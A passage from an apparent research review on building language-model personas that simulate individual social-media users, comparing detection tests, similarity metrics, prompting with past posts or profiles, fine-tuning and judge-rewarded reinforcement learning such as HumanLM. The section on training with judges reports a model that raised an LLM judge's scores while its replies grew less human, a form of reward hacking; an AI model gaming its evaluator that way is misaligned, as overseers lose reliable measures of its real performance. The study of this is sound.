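In other studies, strangers judge which of two replies the real person wrote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed 360 people a user's history, the real reply and a simulated one. People picked the best model's reply as the real one 57% of the time in conversations with chatbots and 50% of the time on Reddit, where the task was noticeably harder. A rate of 50% can mean that the simulation is excellent or that the readers can't judge who wrote a reply.

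This test measures whether a reply is plausible, not whether it matches the real one. The woman has often posted in favour of new homes, so a stranger who had read those posts might think she wrote the reply about homes.

### Sounding human and saying the same thing

A classifier can detect simulated replies that people accept as human. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models answer posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit as particular users, then trained a classifier to separate the simulated replies from human ones. When the prompt included only a written description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. With the best combination of methods for each model, such as adding examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts, accuracy was mostly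 between 75% and 85%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. Even then, emotional tone and toxicity were among the clearest signs that a reply was simulated.

People can miss the signs that text is generated. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tried to tell real Reddit conversations from generated ones, and Pagan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that generated conversations can pass as real. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found that simulated posts could look plausible individually but still be detectable as a group.

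Pagan and colleagues' best-known finding is that making replies sound human conflicts with matching the real reply's meaning. The methods that made replies harder to detect also lowered their median cosine similarity to the real ones, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. They then generated 20 replies to each post and tried two ways of selecting one.

| Selection from 20 replies | Median similarity on X | Median similarity on Reddit |
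|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Most similar to the real reply | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Most likely to pass as human | 0.17 | 0.19 |

These results support a weaker conclusion, that within a set of replies, sounding human and resembling the real reply look roughly unrelated. If the two goals conflicted, selecting for human-sounding text should have lowered similarity, but it left similarity almost unchanged. The two methods would also have selected the same reply less often than the 5% expected by chance, but they did so 5–10% of the time.

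Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter model to be hard to tell from the real user and another to match the content of the real reply. The two copies matched content about equally well, and both did better than the original model. Sounding human and saying the same thing as the person are still separate, so a study has to measure both. GPT-5, for instance, did poorly on sounding human but well on similarity on Reddit, probably because its long replies happened to include more of the person's points.

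### One reply out of many

Every measure that compares a simulated reply with the real one treats the real one as the correct answer. But the woman might have written something else if she had read her neighbour's post an hour later. Suppose she would mention the old trees 50% of the time, the empty bus depot 30% and traffic 20%. The reply she posted on the forum is one draw from these possibilities.

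*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) shows how accuracy scores can be misleading when a person's replies vary. Suppose a woman gives trees as her reason 50% of the time and two other reasons, one of them traffic, 30% and 20% of the time. If her real reply happens to mention traffic, a persona that always mentions traffic scores higher than one that has her probabilities exactly right. Averaging over many posts removes such accidents but still favors a persona that always gives her most likely reason. A persona that always mentions trees would match her reason 50% of the time, while one that varied its reasons exactly as she does would match only 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$), even though it simulates her perfectly.

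The size of the problem depends on how spread out her possible replies are. Wang, Chen and Wen measure this with normalised entropy. If there are $K$ possibilities with probabilities $p_k$,

$$s = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

which is 0 if she would always give the same reply and 1 if all are equally likely. Her three reasons give 0.94. To rank two models reliably on one post, researchers would need a number of repeated answers that grows at least as fast as $K^{2s}$. One reply is therefore a fair guide to her stance, a poorer one to her reasons and a very poor one to her wording.

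Real people rarely answer the same post repeatedly, so Wang, Chen and Wen asked 193 people to divide a set of balls among the options of each of 100 survey questions, according to how likely they were to choose each option. This gives a distribution from one sitting, if people can judge their own tendencies.

Generating several simulated replies is easier and partly solves the problem. Schwager and colleagues average the scores of five runs, which removes much of the noise from the model's randomness but none from the person's own randomness. Pagan and colleagues take the best of 20 replies, which shows what a model can produce. But picking the best reply requires the real one, so this method can't be used to forecast a reply. It also raises the score of any persona whose replies vary, including one given a stranger's history.

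A better use of the samples is to estimate the persona's probabilities. Researchers could generate 20 replies, sort them by reason and let $q_k$ be the share that give reason $k$. The Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts, is then

$$\sum_k (q_k - o_k)^2$$

where $o_k$ is 1 for the reason that the woman gave and 0 for the others, and lower is better. Over many posts, the persona that always mentions trees averages 1.0. The one with her exact probabilities averages 0.62, or about 0.65 when researchers estimate those probabilities from 20 samples. The perfect simulation now wins, although each real reply still occurs only once.

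This works only on average. However many replies are simulated, a single post isn't enough to tell whether the woman's answer was typical of her or something she would rarely say. More samples don't correct a faulty measure either. If an embedding model places the reversal closest to her reply, it will do so in all 20 runs.

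## Putting past posts or a written profile into the prompt

The simplest way to build a persona from someone's posts is to put them in the prompt and leave the model itself unchanged. For the woman on the town forum, the procedure would be:

1. Collect her replies, each with the post it answers, because a reply such as "Not a chance" means nothing on its own.
2. Hold out her latest reply.
3. Choose which of the earlier pairs to include, such as the most recent or those most relevant to the new post.
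4. Put those pairs in the prompt unchanged, have a model summarise them as a profile, or do both.
5. Add an instruction to comment on the new post in keeping with her earlier views and style.
6. Generate a reply, preferably several times, and compare each version with the hidden one.

When Schwager and colleagues supply raw pairs of posts and replies, they format them as an earlier conversation. Each post appears as a message to the model, and the person's reply appears as if the model had written it. *From Individuals to Crowds* (2025), which predicts comments on news, retrieves a user's relevant posts and puts them in the prompt with a description of the user. A model writes this description, which covers the user's interests, language, emotional tone, personality and values.

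### Choosing which posts to include

Active users have often written far more than fits comfortably in a prompt. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, studied Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people had an average of 784 earlier posts and comments. (This is a different team from the one behind the interview personas.) A common way to choose among so many is BM25, a keyword-search formula that scores each old post $d$ against the new post $q$:

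$$\text{score}(d,q) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

$f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the old post $d$, and $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. The post's length is $|d|$, and the average post length is $L$. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ limit how much a post's score rises from repeating a word or from being long.

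Given a new post about building flats on the wood, BM25 would find the woman's posts that mention flats or the wood. It could easily miss her post about a bypass, in which she wrote that no road is worth losing a 300-year-old oak. That post might be the best evidence of how she weighs building against trees.

In the ChangeMyView study, choosing past posts by their similarity to the new one helped very little. The model had to predict whether a comment had changed the mind of the person who started the thread. When Llama 3.3 70B received a plain summary of the selected posts, its F1 was 0.406 with the most recent posts and 0.398 with random ones, compared with 0.398 and 0.380 for two similarity methods, BM25 and embedding search. The least useful posts were more likely than the most useful ones to share the thread's topic or type of claim. This is probably because the person had already explained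 their view of the topic in the thread, whereas posts on other subjects could reveal the values or experiences behind it.

Park, Park and colleagues also found that a post's usefulness score for one of their three prediction models hardly predicted its score for the others, with rank correlations close to zero. They conclude that each model needs different posts, but the correlations would also be close to zero if the scores were mostly noise.

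Posts on the same topic may matter more when the model has to predict a stance that the person hasn't stated. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, compared four methods of building personas from people's earlier survey answers. The methods that retrieved relevant answers showed the clearest gains, but predictions for individuals were still limited.

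### What a profile discards and what raw posts leave open

A profile of the woman might read, "You support new housing and care about the local environment. You write bluntly." This is true but omits how often she has argued for each cause, which sites she has suggested and whether she has ever accepted the loss of a tree. The model still has to answer a question about the flats. According to *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, simulators fill such gaps with assumptions that often lead to generic behaviour.

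Raw posts preserve these details, but while writing the reply the model has to work out which remarks were sarcastic, which views she still holds and which of her principles applies to the new case. A good profile could settle some of these questions in advance, for example by stating that she supports new homes only on previously developed land.

Profiles can also add things that the posts don't support. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives examples of four kinds of statement. A model that writes "enjoys rock climbing" about someone who has just described a climbing trip is reporting evidence. Calling someone a possible night owl because they watched anime all night is a reasonable inference. Saying that a software engineer's flat has a "modern and functional design" is a stereotype, and saying that a climber with a cat wants to meet an adventurous partner is invention.

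*Wiki-Talkie* (2026) checked 50 model-written profiles of Wikipedia editors and found that every profile contained relevant information that the editor's own page supported. But the profiles left out some of the interests and affiliations that editors had declared, with no clear pattern. When editors hadn't stated their gender, the model typically inferred it from gendered words and first names.

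Whether a profile predicts better than the raw record depends partly on the model. The table shows F1 scores from the ChangeMyView study.

| Information about the person | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.328 | 0.253 |
| Raw retrieved posts | 0.295 | 0.418 | 0.132 |
| Plain profile of retrieved posts | 0.389 | 0.393 | 0.170 |
| Profile from a model trained for this task | 0.400 | 0.466 | 0.279 |

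The smallest model did worse with raw posts than with neither posts nor a profile, but a plain profile helped it. The 70B model did slightly better with raw posts than with a plain profile, while GPT-4o mini did worse with either than with neither. All three did best with a profile from a model trained to write profiles that improved the predictions, although part of that gain may come from changing how often the models predicted a change of mind. The area under the curve (AUC), which is not affected by how often they did so, rose only from 0.654 to 0.683 for the 70B model and fell slightly for GPT-4o mini. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a comment that changed the person's mind above one that didn't.

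In the original tests for *Twin-2K-500* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate when given people's full survey answers as text (71.7%) than when given a summary (68.0%). A structured version of the answers gave 70.5%, but adding the summary to it reduced accuracy to 67.9%. The summary itself therefore seems to have lowered accuracy, perhaps by drawing the model towards a simplified picture of the person.

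Researchers can improve a profile by testing and correcting it. In *Learning User Representations*, a model drafts a profile from a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, and a simulator uses the profile to recreate the person's side. A judge then describes where the simulation differs from the original, and the first model revises the profile. Average fidelity, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 3.4 to 4.9 after one round and to 6.1 after ten. These scores measure how well a profile conveys the conversation it was based on, so they don't establish how well it would predict something new. For the woman, researchers could revise a profile until it reproduced her older replies and then test it on a later one.

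### Schwager and colleagues' comment-prediction study

The February 2026 study by Schwager and colleagues compares raw history with profiles on social-media replies. It uses Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral, each with about eight billion parameters. The English data are tweets and replies from accounts followed by 100 politically active users. The German data are tweets about politics, and the Luxembourgish data are comments on the news site RTL.

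The researchers removed replies with links or images and held out each user's last remaining reply. They then gave the model the user's 3 to 29 earlier replies, a profile of the user, both or neither. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote the profiles, which described who the person seemed to be, how they wrote, what they believed and how they behaved online.

The researchers tested each model on 650 users per language, before and after training it on the replies of 3,800 other users. The table gives the English results for Llama 3.1, with arrows pointing from the score before training to the score after. The length ratio is the length of the simulated replies divided by that of the real ones.

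| Information in the prompt | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | Length ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 → 0.076 | 0.079 → 0.207 | 4.42 → 1.00 | 0.615 → 0.418 |
| Profile | 0.005 → 0.079 | 0.084 → 0.220 | 4.91 → 0.94 | 0.513 → 0.407 |
| History | 0.054 → 0.077 | 0.182 → 0.229 | 1.12 → 1.09 | 0.428 → 0.399 |
| Profile and history | 0.053 → 0.083 | 0.190 → 0.229 | 1.11 → 0.96 | 0.420 → 0.397 |

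Given only a profile, the untrained model wrote replies almost five times too long. A few examples evidently convey what a reply on X looks like, which a description of someone's style doesn't. After training, adding the profile to the person's past posts brought almost no improvement. Schwager and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer people's real posts to written descriptions.

### How much of the improvement is about the person

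From the worst condition to the best, the embedding distance (lower means closer in meaning) falls by 0.615 − 0.397 = 0.218. But training alone, with no information about the person, lowers it by 0.615 − 0.418 = 0.197. The share of the improvement that needs no information about the person is therefore

$$\frac{0.197}{0.218} \approx 0.90$$

or about nine tenths. The trained model that knew nothing about the person even scored slightly better than the untrained model with both the profile and the history (0.418 against 0.420). Once the model was trained, the profile and history together improved the distance by only 0.021. The scores hardly varied between runs, so the model's own randomness is unlikely to explain this gain, but it is small.

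The nine-tenths share depends on the order of the steps. Adding the profile and history first lowers the distance by 0.195, and training then lowers it by only another 0.023. Each step can produce most of the improvement alone, so they must largely be doing the same thing. Much of the improvement probably comes from getting the model to write short, informal replies, since either step brings the length ratio from 4.4 down to about 1.

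The model could learn that from any user's replies. Schwager and colleagues recommend giving an untrained model generic examples when a person's own posts aren't available. But none of their four conditions tests this, so the study has no swap control and can't show how much of the 0.195 came from the person's own views and style. Even the remaining 0.021 might not be specific to the individual, because the history of another user with similar politics could have produced some of it.

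Equal reductions in distance also don't always mean equal gains in fidelity. The first 0.197 may mostly reflect the difference between a short essay and a tweet, while the last 0.021 could include replies whose stance changed from wrong to right. In the example of the pointless meeting, a sympathetic reply was 0.36 closer to the real one than a hostile reply. If every correction were that large, fixing about 6 replies in 100 would produce the whole 0.021. The same reduction could equally come from tiny changes in wording across all 650 users. Stance labels would have helped to distinguish the two.

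Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, did run a swap control, though on behaviour instead of views. They asked models to predict what 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou would do next, such as liking or sharing a video. Qwen3-235B had an AUC of 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's, where 0.5 is chance. Only the user's own history improved the predictions. But a history also shows how often someone presses "like" at all, which helps predict the next like without revealing anything about their opinions.

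### More history, and other languages

The untrained Llama needed about five past replies before its output settled to a sensible length, while the trained one wrote replies of normal length with none. The trained model's BLEU and ROUGE-1 scores tended to rise all the way to 29 replies, so Schwager and colleagues found no point at which more history stopped helping. But both scores measure shared words, so the gains could come from reusing a person's favourite phrases. The number of users also varied with the length of history, so part of the trend may reflect differences between people who post a lot and people who don't.

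Training improved every score for all three models in English, but results in the other languages were mixed. In German, Llama's BLEU rose from 0.065 to 0.095, but its distance barely changed, from 0.509 to 0.504. In Luxembourgish, scores for form improved while scores for meaning got worse.

| Model (Luxembourgish) | BLEU | Length ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.007 → 0.009 | 1.29 → 0.90 | 0.579 → 0.605 |
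| Qwen3 | 0.003 → 0.008 | 2.43 → 0.89 | 0.578 → 0.610 |
| Ministral | 0.003 → 0.010 | 2.98 → 1.08 | 0.583 → 0.597 |

The trained models wrote comments of about the right length, but the meaning was further from what people had said. An embedding model made for Luxembourgish showed the same deterioration, so the cause is unlikely to be a scoring model that handles Luxembourgish poorly. Schwager and colleagues suggest that the models had too weak a grasp of the language to learn more than its surface. They also warn against comparing the languages directly, because comments on a moderated news site may be harder to predict than tweets. Larger models might avoid the problem, but the study didn't test any in Luxembourgish.

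Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025), in *BluePrint*, found a similar split in English, using personas of user groups instead of individuals. Readers picked out the human post 72% of the time against the best untrained model, but only 56% against the best trained one. The F1 score for predicting users' actions, such as liking or replying, rose only from 0.33 to 0.35.

### PsyMemBehav: inferred traits and retrieved memories

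*PsyMemBehav*, from October 2026, combines a much more elaborate profile with retrieved posts. Its data cover 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, or about 950 each. A model infers 41 traits from each user's earlier activity. Twenty-two are general, such as personality, values and moral concerns, and 19 concern online behaviour, such as how often the person replies or how easily they might believe misinformation. These traits are the model's guesses, not psychological test results. BM25 then retrieves the five past actions most relevant to the current thread.

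The model first selects the traits and memories relevant to the thread. It then chooses which post or comment to respond to, decides whether to comment, like or repost, and writes text only if it comments. Its training has two stages. In the first, another model is given what each user really did and writes plausible reasoning that leads to it, and the simulator learns to produce both the reasoning and the action. In the second, the simulator learns to prefer the better of two such attempts. The researchers trained versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters and tested them on users outside the training set.

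| Model | Right target | Right action | Stance | Average reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before this training | 47.9% | 56.6% | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 66.1% | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| *PsyMemBehav* 27B | 65.3% | 71.4% | 68.9 | 59.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored stance and reply quality from 0 to 100. On 150 replies, its average quality score was close to that of human raters (55.5 against 54.4), but its stance scores were about four points higher than theirs. The trained model led on most measures, but GPT-5.4 was marginally ahead on stance, so the extra training brought no advantage over GPT-5.4 for finding out what a person thinks.

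All the models received the same traits and memories, so the table can't show how much those helped. The researchers' ablations, which remove one component at a time, give some indication. They used the 9B model after its first stage of training, when its average reply quality was 43.4. The score fell to 39.7 without the general traits, 41.1 without the online traits, and 38.8 without the step that selects relevant evidence. Reply quality was highest with five retrieved memories. By comparison, the full training raised the 9B model from 35.6 to 48.8.

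These results suggest that the traits helped, but none of the ablations gives the model another user's traits and memories. The study also includes only occasions when the user did something, so it doesn't test whether a persona of the woman can predict that she would read about the flats and say nothing.

### Taking sides too often

The researchers also had groups of personas continue real discussions. In one thread that they present as representative, 17% of the real comments supported or opposed the main claim. The share was 44% to 56% for the general-purpose models and 30% for *PsyMemBehav*. In an example from such a thread, about the suspicious timing of a decision, the real user wrote that the timing might just be due to production schedules, while GPT-5.4 wrote that it "feels awfully convenient".

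Cirulli and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's simulated comments supported the community's candidate more often than the real comments did. A prompt full of someone's values and past opinions may lead a model to express them at every opportunity, whereas people often just make a joke, ask a question or add a detail.

But this is a single thread, and it seems to have been unusually bad for the general-purpose models. Adding up the differences between the simulated and real shares of supportive, opposed and neutral comments gives a distance between 0 and 2. GPT-5.4's distance was 0.79 in this thread but 0.175 over the whole test set, where *PsyMemBehav* scored 0.155. Either GPT-5.4 usually came much closer to the real mix of stances, or errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better overall, at 0.32 compared with 0.73 in this thread.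 The overall distances can't be used to tell whether the models' errors came from taking sides too often or from choosing the wrong side.

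## Training a model to reply as particular people

Training, unlike prompting, changes a model's parameters. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the words of real replies, and reinforcement learning, which has the model write its own replies and rewards those that score well when compared with the real ones.

### Learning to imitate real replies

For supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect real replies, each with the post it answers and some information about its author. Write $x$ for the post and the information, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the real reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

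$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to every token the person wrote.

Most studies train one model on many people's replies, as Schwager and colleagues did, and rely on the prompt to identify the author. The alternative is to train separately for each person. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which simulates individual users of role-playing chatbots, gives each user an adapter, so the prompt needs no profile. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained on that user's messages while the rest of the model stays fixed. Training all the parameters did best in a small comparison on two users, but the researchers chose adapters because they need far fewer resources. With fewer than 1,000 examples per user, training all the parameters was also more likely to make the model memorise individual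 messages.

A model trained to imitate a person can miss their view because the loss counts every token, and few tokens express the view. Suppose each of the 14 words in the woman's reply, "For God's sake, don't build on that wood. You can't replant trees that old," is one token, and the model gives "don't" and "just" a probability of 0.5 each after "sake". Learning her stance perfectly would raise the probability of "don't" to 1 and reduce the loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Making each of the other 13 words 10% more likely would reduce it by $13 \ln 1.1 \approx 1.24$, so predicting her phrasing slightly better lowers the loss more than learning her stance does.

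With unlimited data, a model would still have to assign the right probability to each stance to reach the lowest loss. But real datasets contain only a few replies per person, and wording is easier to learn from them than stance because much of it is common to everyone on the forum.

### Why assistant training makes replies milder

The choice of starting model matters too. Assistant training favours some replies over others, usually the helpful and polite ones. In an idealised form, it changes the probability of a reply $u$ in context $c$ to

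$$p_{\text{new}}(u \mid c) \propto p_{\text{old}}(u \mid c)\, e^{r(u,c)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training resists change. Suppose a pretrained model expects an angry reply from the woman nine times in ten and a measured one otherwise. If the measured reply earns $3\beta$ more reward, its odds rise about twentyfold, from 1:9 to 20:9, and its probability goes from 10% to 69%. A profile that describes her as blunt then has to overcome that preference.

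*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) notes that commercial models often avoid giving personal opinions, especially on controversial subjects. Training on social media data brought most of the models in that study closer to human answers on the SimBench benchmark, although one that was already strong did not improve.

Kang makes the fullest case for starting from pretrained models instead of assistant models. Kang argues that asking an assistant to play a user produces the assistant's interpretation of how a user should behave. One test measured the probability each model assigned to real human messages. On Reddit, the average probability per token (a geometric mean) was 9.3% for the pretrained version of Mistral Small and 7.4% for its assistant version. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 7.5% and 1.2%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

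In an example from a travel-planning task, the simulated user had ten private preferences, including outdoor seating because of Covid, and the conversation opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human and the pretrained model both said they were fine, but the assistant version immediately asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seats. Assistant versions expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did. A persona of the woman with the same habit would bring up housing and trees even in reply to a greeting.

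Kang's main measure of overall similarity, MAUVE, compares a whole set of simulated messages with a whole set of real ones. Shuffling the simulated messages among the conversations would leave the score unchanged, so a high score can't show that any message suits its supposed author.

Other studies mostly agree about the starting point. Pagan and colleagues found that the pretrained versions of three models wrote social media replies that were harder to detect than those of their assistant versions. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to imitate chatbot users and got better predictions when they started from a pretrained model. Before that training, however, the assistant version did better. With a summary of the user's aim in the prompt, the pretrained Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48 and the assistant version 21, where lower perplexity means better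 predictions of real messages. The model trained from the pretrained version reached 4.3. Pretrained models are sensitive to prompt layout, which may explain the disagreement with Kang.

Pretrained models can also drift off topic or lose track of what the person wanted. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a pretrained model write several candidate replies and an assistant model choose one without rewriting it. This kept nearly all of the pretrained model's variety. However, if a persona has unpopular opinions, the assistant could keep choosing the mildest candidate.

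### Rewarding a match in meaning

Reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to reproduce anyone's exact words. In the version that most of these studies use, called GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to the same post, a judge gives each a reward $r_i$, and training makes each reply more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\text{sd}(r)$ its standard deviation.

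Suppose the judge gives the four replies that the persona might have written for the woman the scores suggested earlier: 0.95 for the paraphrase, 0.2 for the traffic reply and 0 for the other two. The average is about 0.29, so $A$ is 1.7 for the paraphrase and −0.2 for the traffic reply. Training would make the traffic reply less likely even though its stance was right, because the single score combines the stance and the reason.

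### How HumanLM works

Wu and colleagues, a team mainly from Stanford, designed HumanLM (March 2026) to address this problem. The model learns to describe six aspects of what lies behind a reply, which the team calls state dimensions, and receives a separate score for each. The examples in the table are for the woman's reply.

| State dimension | What the model has to describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
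| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | Some losses can't be undone |
| Goal | What the reply is trying to do | Persuade readers to oppose the site |
| Value | What the person thinks should matter | Ancient trees deserve protection |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with a named target | Strongly opposes building on the wood |
| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Strong anger at the council's decision |
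| Communication | Tone and structure | Blunt, with one short reason |

Training and use then go as follows:

1. The model receives a person's profile and a post, but not the real reply.
2. The training program picks one dimension at random, and the model writes several descriptions of the person's state on it.
3. A judge, GPT-5 mini, compares these descriptions with the real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. It scores them side by side, because separately it might give full marks to both a vague description and a precise one.
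4. GRPO makes the better descriptions more likely.
5. In the same training, the model also writes complete replies, and the judge scores those as well.
6. When the model has to simulate someone, it first reasons about the person's likely states, then writes a reply based on that reasoning. It has no judge and no real reply to consult.

With separate scores, the traffic reply's stance would earn full marks and its reason would not.

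The judge infers the states from one reply, and nobody asks the person who wrote it whether they are right. This can penalise the model for true statements. For example, the model would be correct to write that the woman supports new homes, but the judge might mark this as unsupported because her reply about the wood contains no evidence of it. HumanLM therefore learns which states a reply expresses, which is narrower than what the person thinks.

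### Humanual and the scores

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on Humanual, their collection of about 216,000 responses by 26,000 people from six sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each person's profile from at most 20 of their earliest responses. The chatbot conversations had no profiles because they lacked reliable user identifiers. The researchers split the other five sets by date and kept later posts for testing. They split the chatbot set within each conversation and used the earliest 80% of turns for training.

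The scores below are out of 100. HumanLM and most of the alternatives use Qwen3-8B, a small assistant model. The "best alternative" is the other method that scored highest on that set, which can be the untrained model.

| Source | People | Responses | Untrained | Best alternative | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos | 10,900 | 43,273 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Amazon book reviews | 209 | 40,136 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
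| Reddit threads on personal disputes | 4,567 | 45,716 | 18.7 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Comments on political blogs | 5,303 | 50,273 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 4,801 | 29,334 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Enron emails | 399 | 7,577 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Average of the six | | | 9.5 | 11.3 | 13.2 |

The main result is an average relative gain of 16.3% over the best alternatives, which is less than two points out of 100 in absolute terms. A score of 13.2 means that most replies missed most of what the person said or added things they hadn't said. It doesn't mean that 13% of replies were right, because the judge's instructions are strict.

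The test is also easier in one respect than simulating a stranger. Wu and colleagues removed people who appeared only in the test data, so the trained models had already learned from other replies by everyone they had to simulate. Because every method received the target person's own profile, the comparison shows which training worked best but not how much the profile contributed. A swap control, in which the model receives someone else's profile, would have helped measure that contribution.

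Supervised fine-tuning did worst, with an average of 6.5, below the untrained model. Wu and colleagues found on inspection that its replies imitated people's tone well but ran too long and frequently took the opposite side from the real person. They don't report how often. The judge's separate scores for stance fit the description:

| Method | News | Personal disputes | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
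| Untrained | 10.3 | 38.8 | 20.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the reply score, with reasoning | 13.6 | 45.4 | 24.4 |
| HumanLM | 14.1 | 49.9 | 22.7 |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the stance score on political blogs. Part of the drop may come from how fine-tuning and reinforcement learning treat uncertainty. A model that imitates a person well varies its replies as the person would, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the reply most likely to score well. A model trained with reinforcement learning will therefore score higher against a single real reply, even when both models capture the person's views equally well.

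On political blogs, the set closest to this report's subject, ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning scored higher on stance than HumanLM (24.4 against 22.7). On personal disputes, HumanLM had the best stance score but matched people's beliefs slightly less well than the untrained model with reasoning (26.9 against 29.8). Scoring the six dimensions separately seems to have improved replies overall, but not on every dimension.

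### The study with participants

Wu and colleagues also had 111 participants compare replies from three models with their own reply to a Reddit post about a personal dispute. HumanLM's reply was judged the most similar by 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning. If the models were equally good, each would have been chosen about a third of the time. HumanLM's average similarity rating was 6.5 out of 10, and its lead over both other models was statistically significant.

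The number of participants is uncertain. The conference abstract by Wu and colleagues lists 37, exactly a third of 111, and the study's form had a note that returning participants' earlier answers would already be filled in. The 111 may therefore be sessions, with some people taking part more than once. If so, the significance tests overstate how certain the result is.

The profiles in this study came from participants, who ranked their values and answered questions about how they handle criticism from relatives, when they forgive someone and how they express disagreement. Their answers bear directly on family disputes, but a person's past posts might never mention these topics. The study is good evidence that people find HumanLM's replies closer to their own than similar models' replies, but it didn't test profiles built from past posts.

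### Training and testing with judges

A model trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises them, including patterns unrelated to the person being simulated. In a severe case, reported in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on everyday conversations, with another copy of the same small model as the judge. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the average log-probability of the real human replies (closer to zero is better) fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 when the model reasoned before replying.

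That fall alone might only mean that the model had settled on one way of replying. But when human raters chose the more natural and appropriate of a real and a simulated reply, they picked the original model's reply 36.5% of the time and never picked one from the judge-trained models. The trained models wrote long replies full of reassurance, repeated earlier remarks and sometimes offered several possible answers in brackets.

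Supervised fine-tuning raised the preference rate to 47.25%, and a method that rewarded reasoning only for making the real reply more probable raised it to 49.75%. This is almost the reverse of the ranking on Humanual, but the two studies measured different things. Gandhi and colleagues simulated people in general and asked whether a reply was natural, so a model could do well even if its replies took the wrong side.

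Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated specific users and found that two kinds of reinforcement learning with judges worked better than supervised fine-tuning. Training mattered more than size in their tests, since GPT-5 without this training was not much better than an eight-billion-parameter model without it. Rewarding the probability of the real reply worked less well than the judge-based rewards, but an LLM judge made that comparison, and they left this method out of their test with human raters.

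HumanLM has better protection than the model in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Its training judge was much stronger and was instructed to penalise excess length and give zero for copying the context. Wu and colleagues also tested with a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, from the one used in training. A third judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which they tried only on political blogs, ranked the methods in the same order. Still, a model can learn to satisfy the written instructions and not just a particular judge, and changing the judge doesn't remove that risk if the instructions stay largely the same.

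HumanLM also scored highest on embedding similarity, which does not involve a judge. It averaged 45.7 out of 100, compared with 43.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning and 42.5 for the untrained model with reasoning. More than half of its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning came from the chatbot conversations, where the models had no profiles. The lead was 0.6 points on political blogs, and HumanLM was slightly behind on personal disputes. These results support the claim that HumanLM's replies are better in general, but give much less support to the claim that it better expresses a particular person's opinions.

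Other teams can repeat only some of this work. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) used the HumanLM version trained on personal disputes as a baseline because Wu and colleagues had not released the others.

### Learning from prediction markets

Data on individuals is scarce and rarely includes the reasoning behind a reply. In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (October 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues try to learn that reasoning from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The price of a bet reflects the participants' combined judgement, so a change in price after a piece of news shows how that judgement changed.

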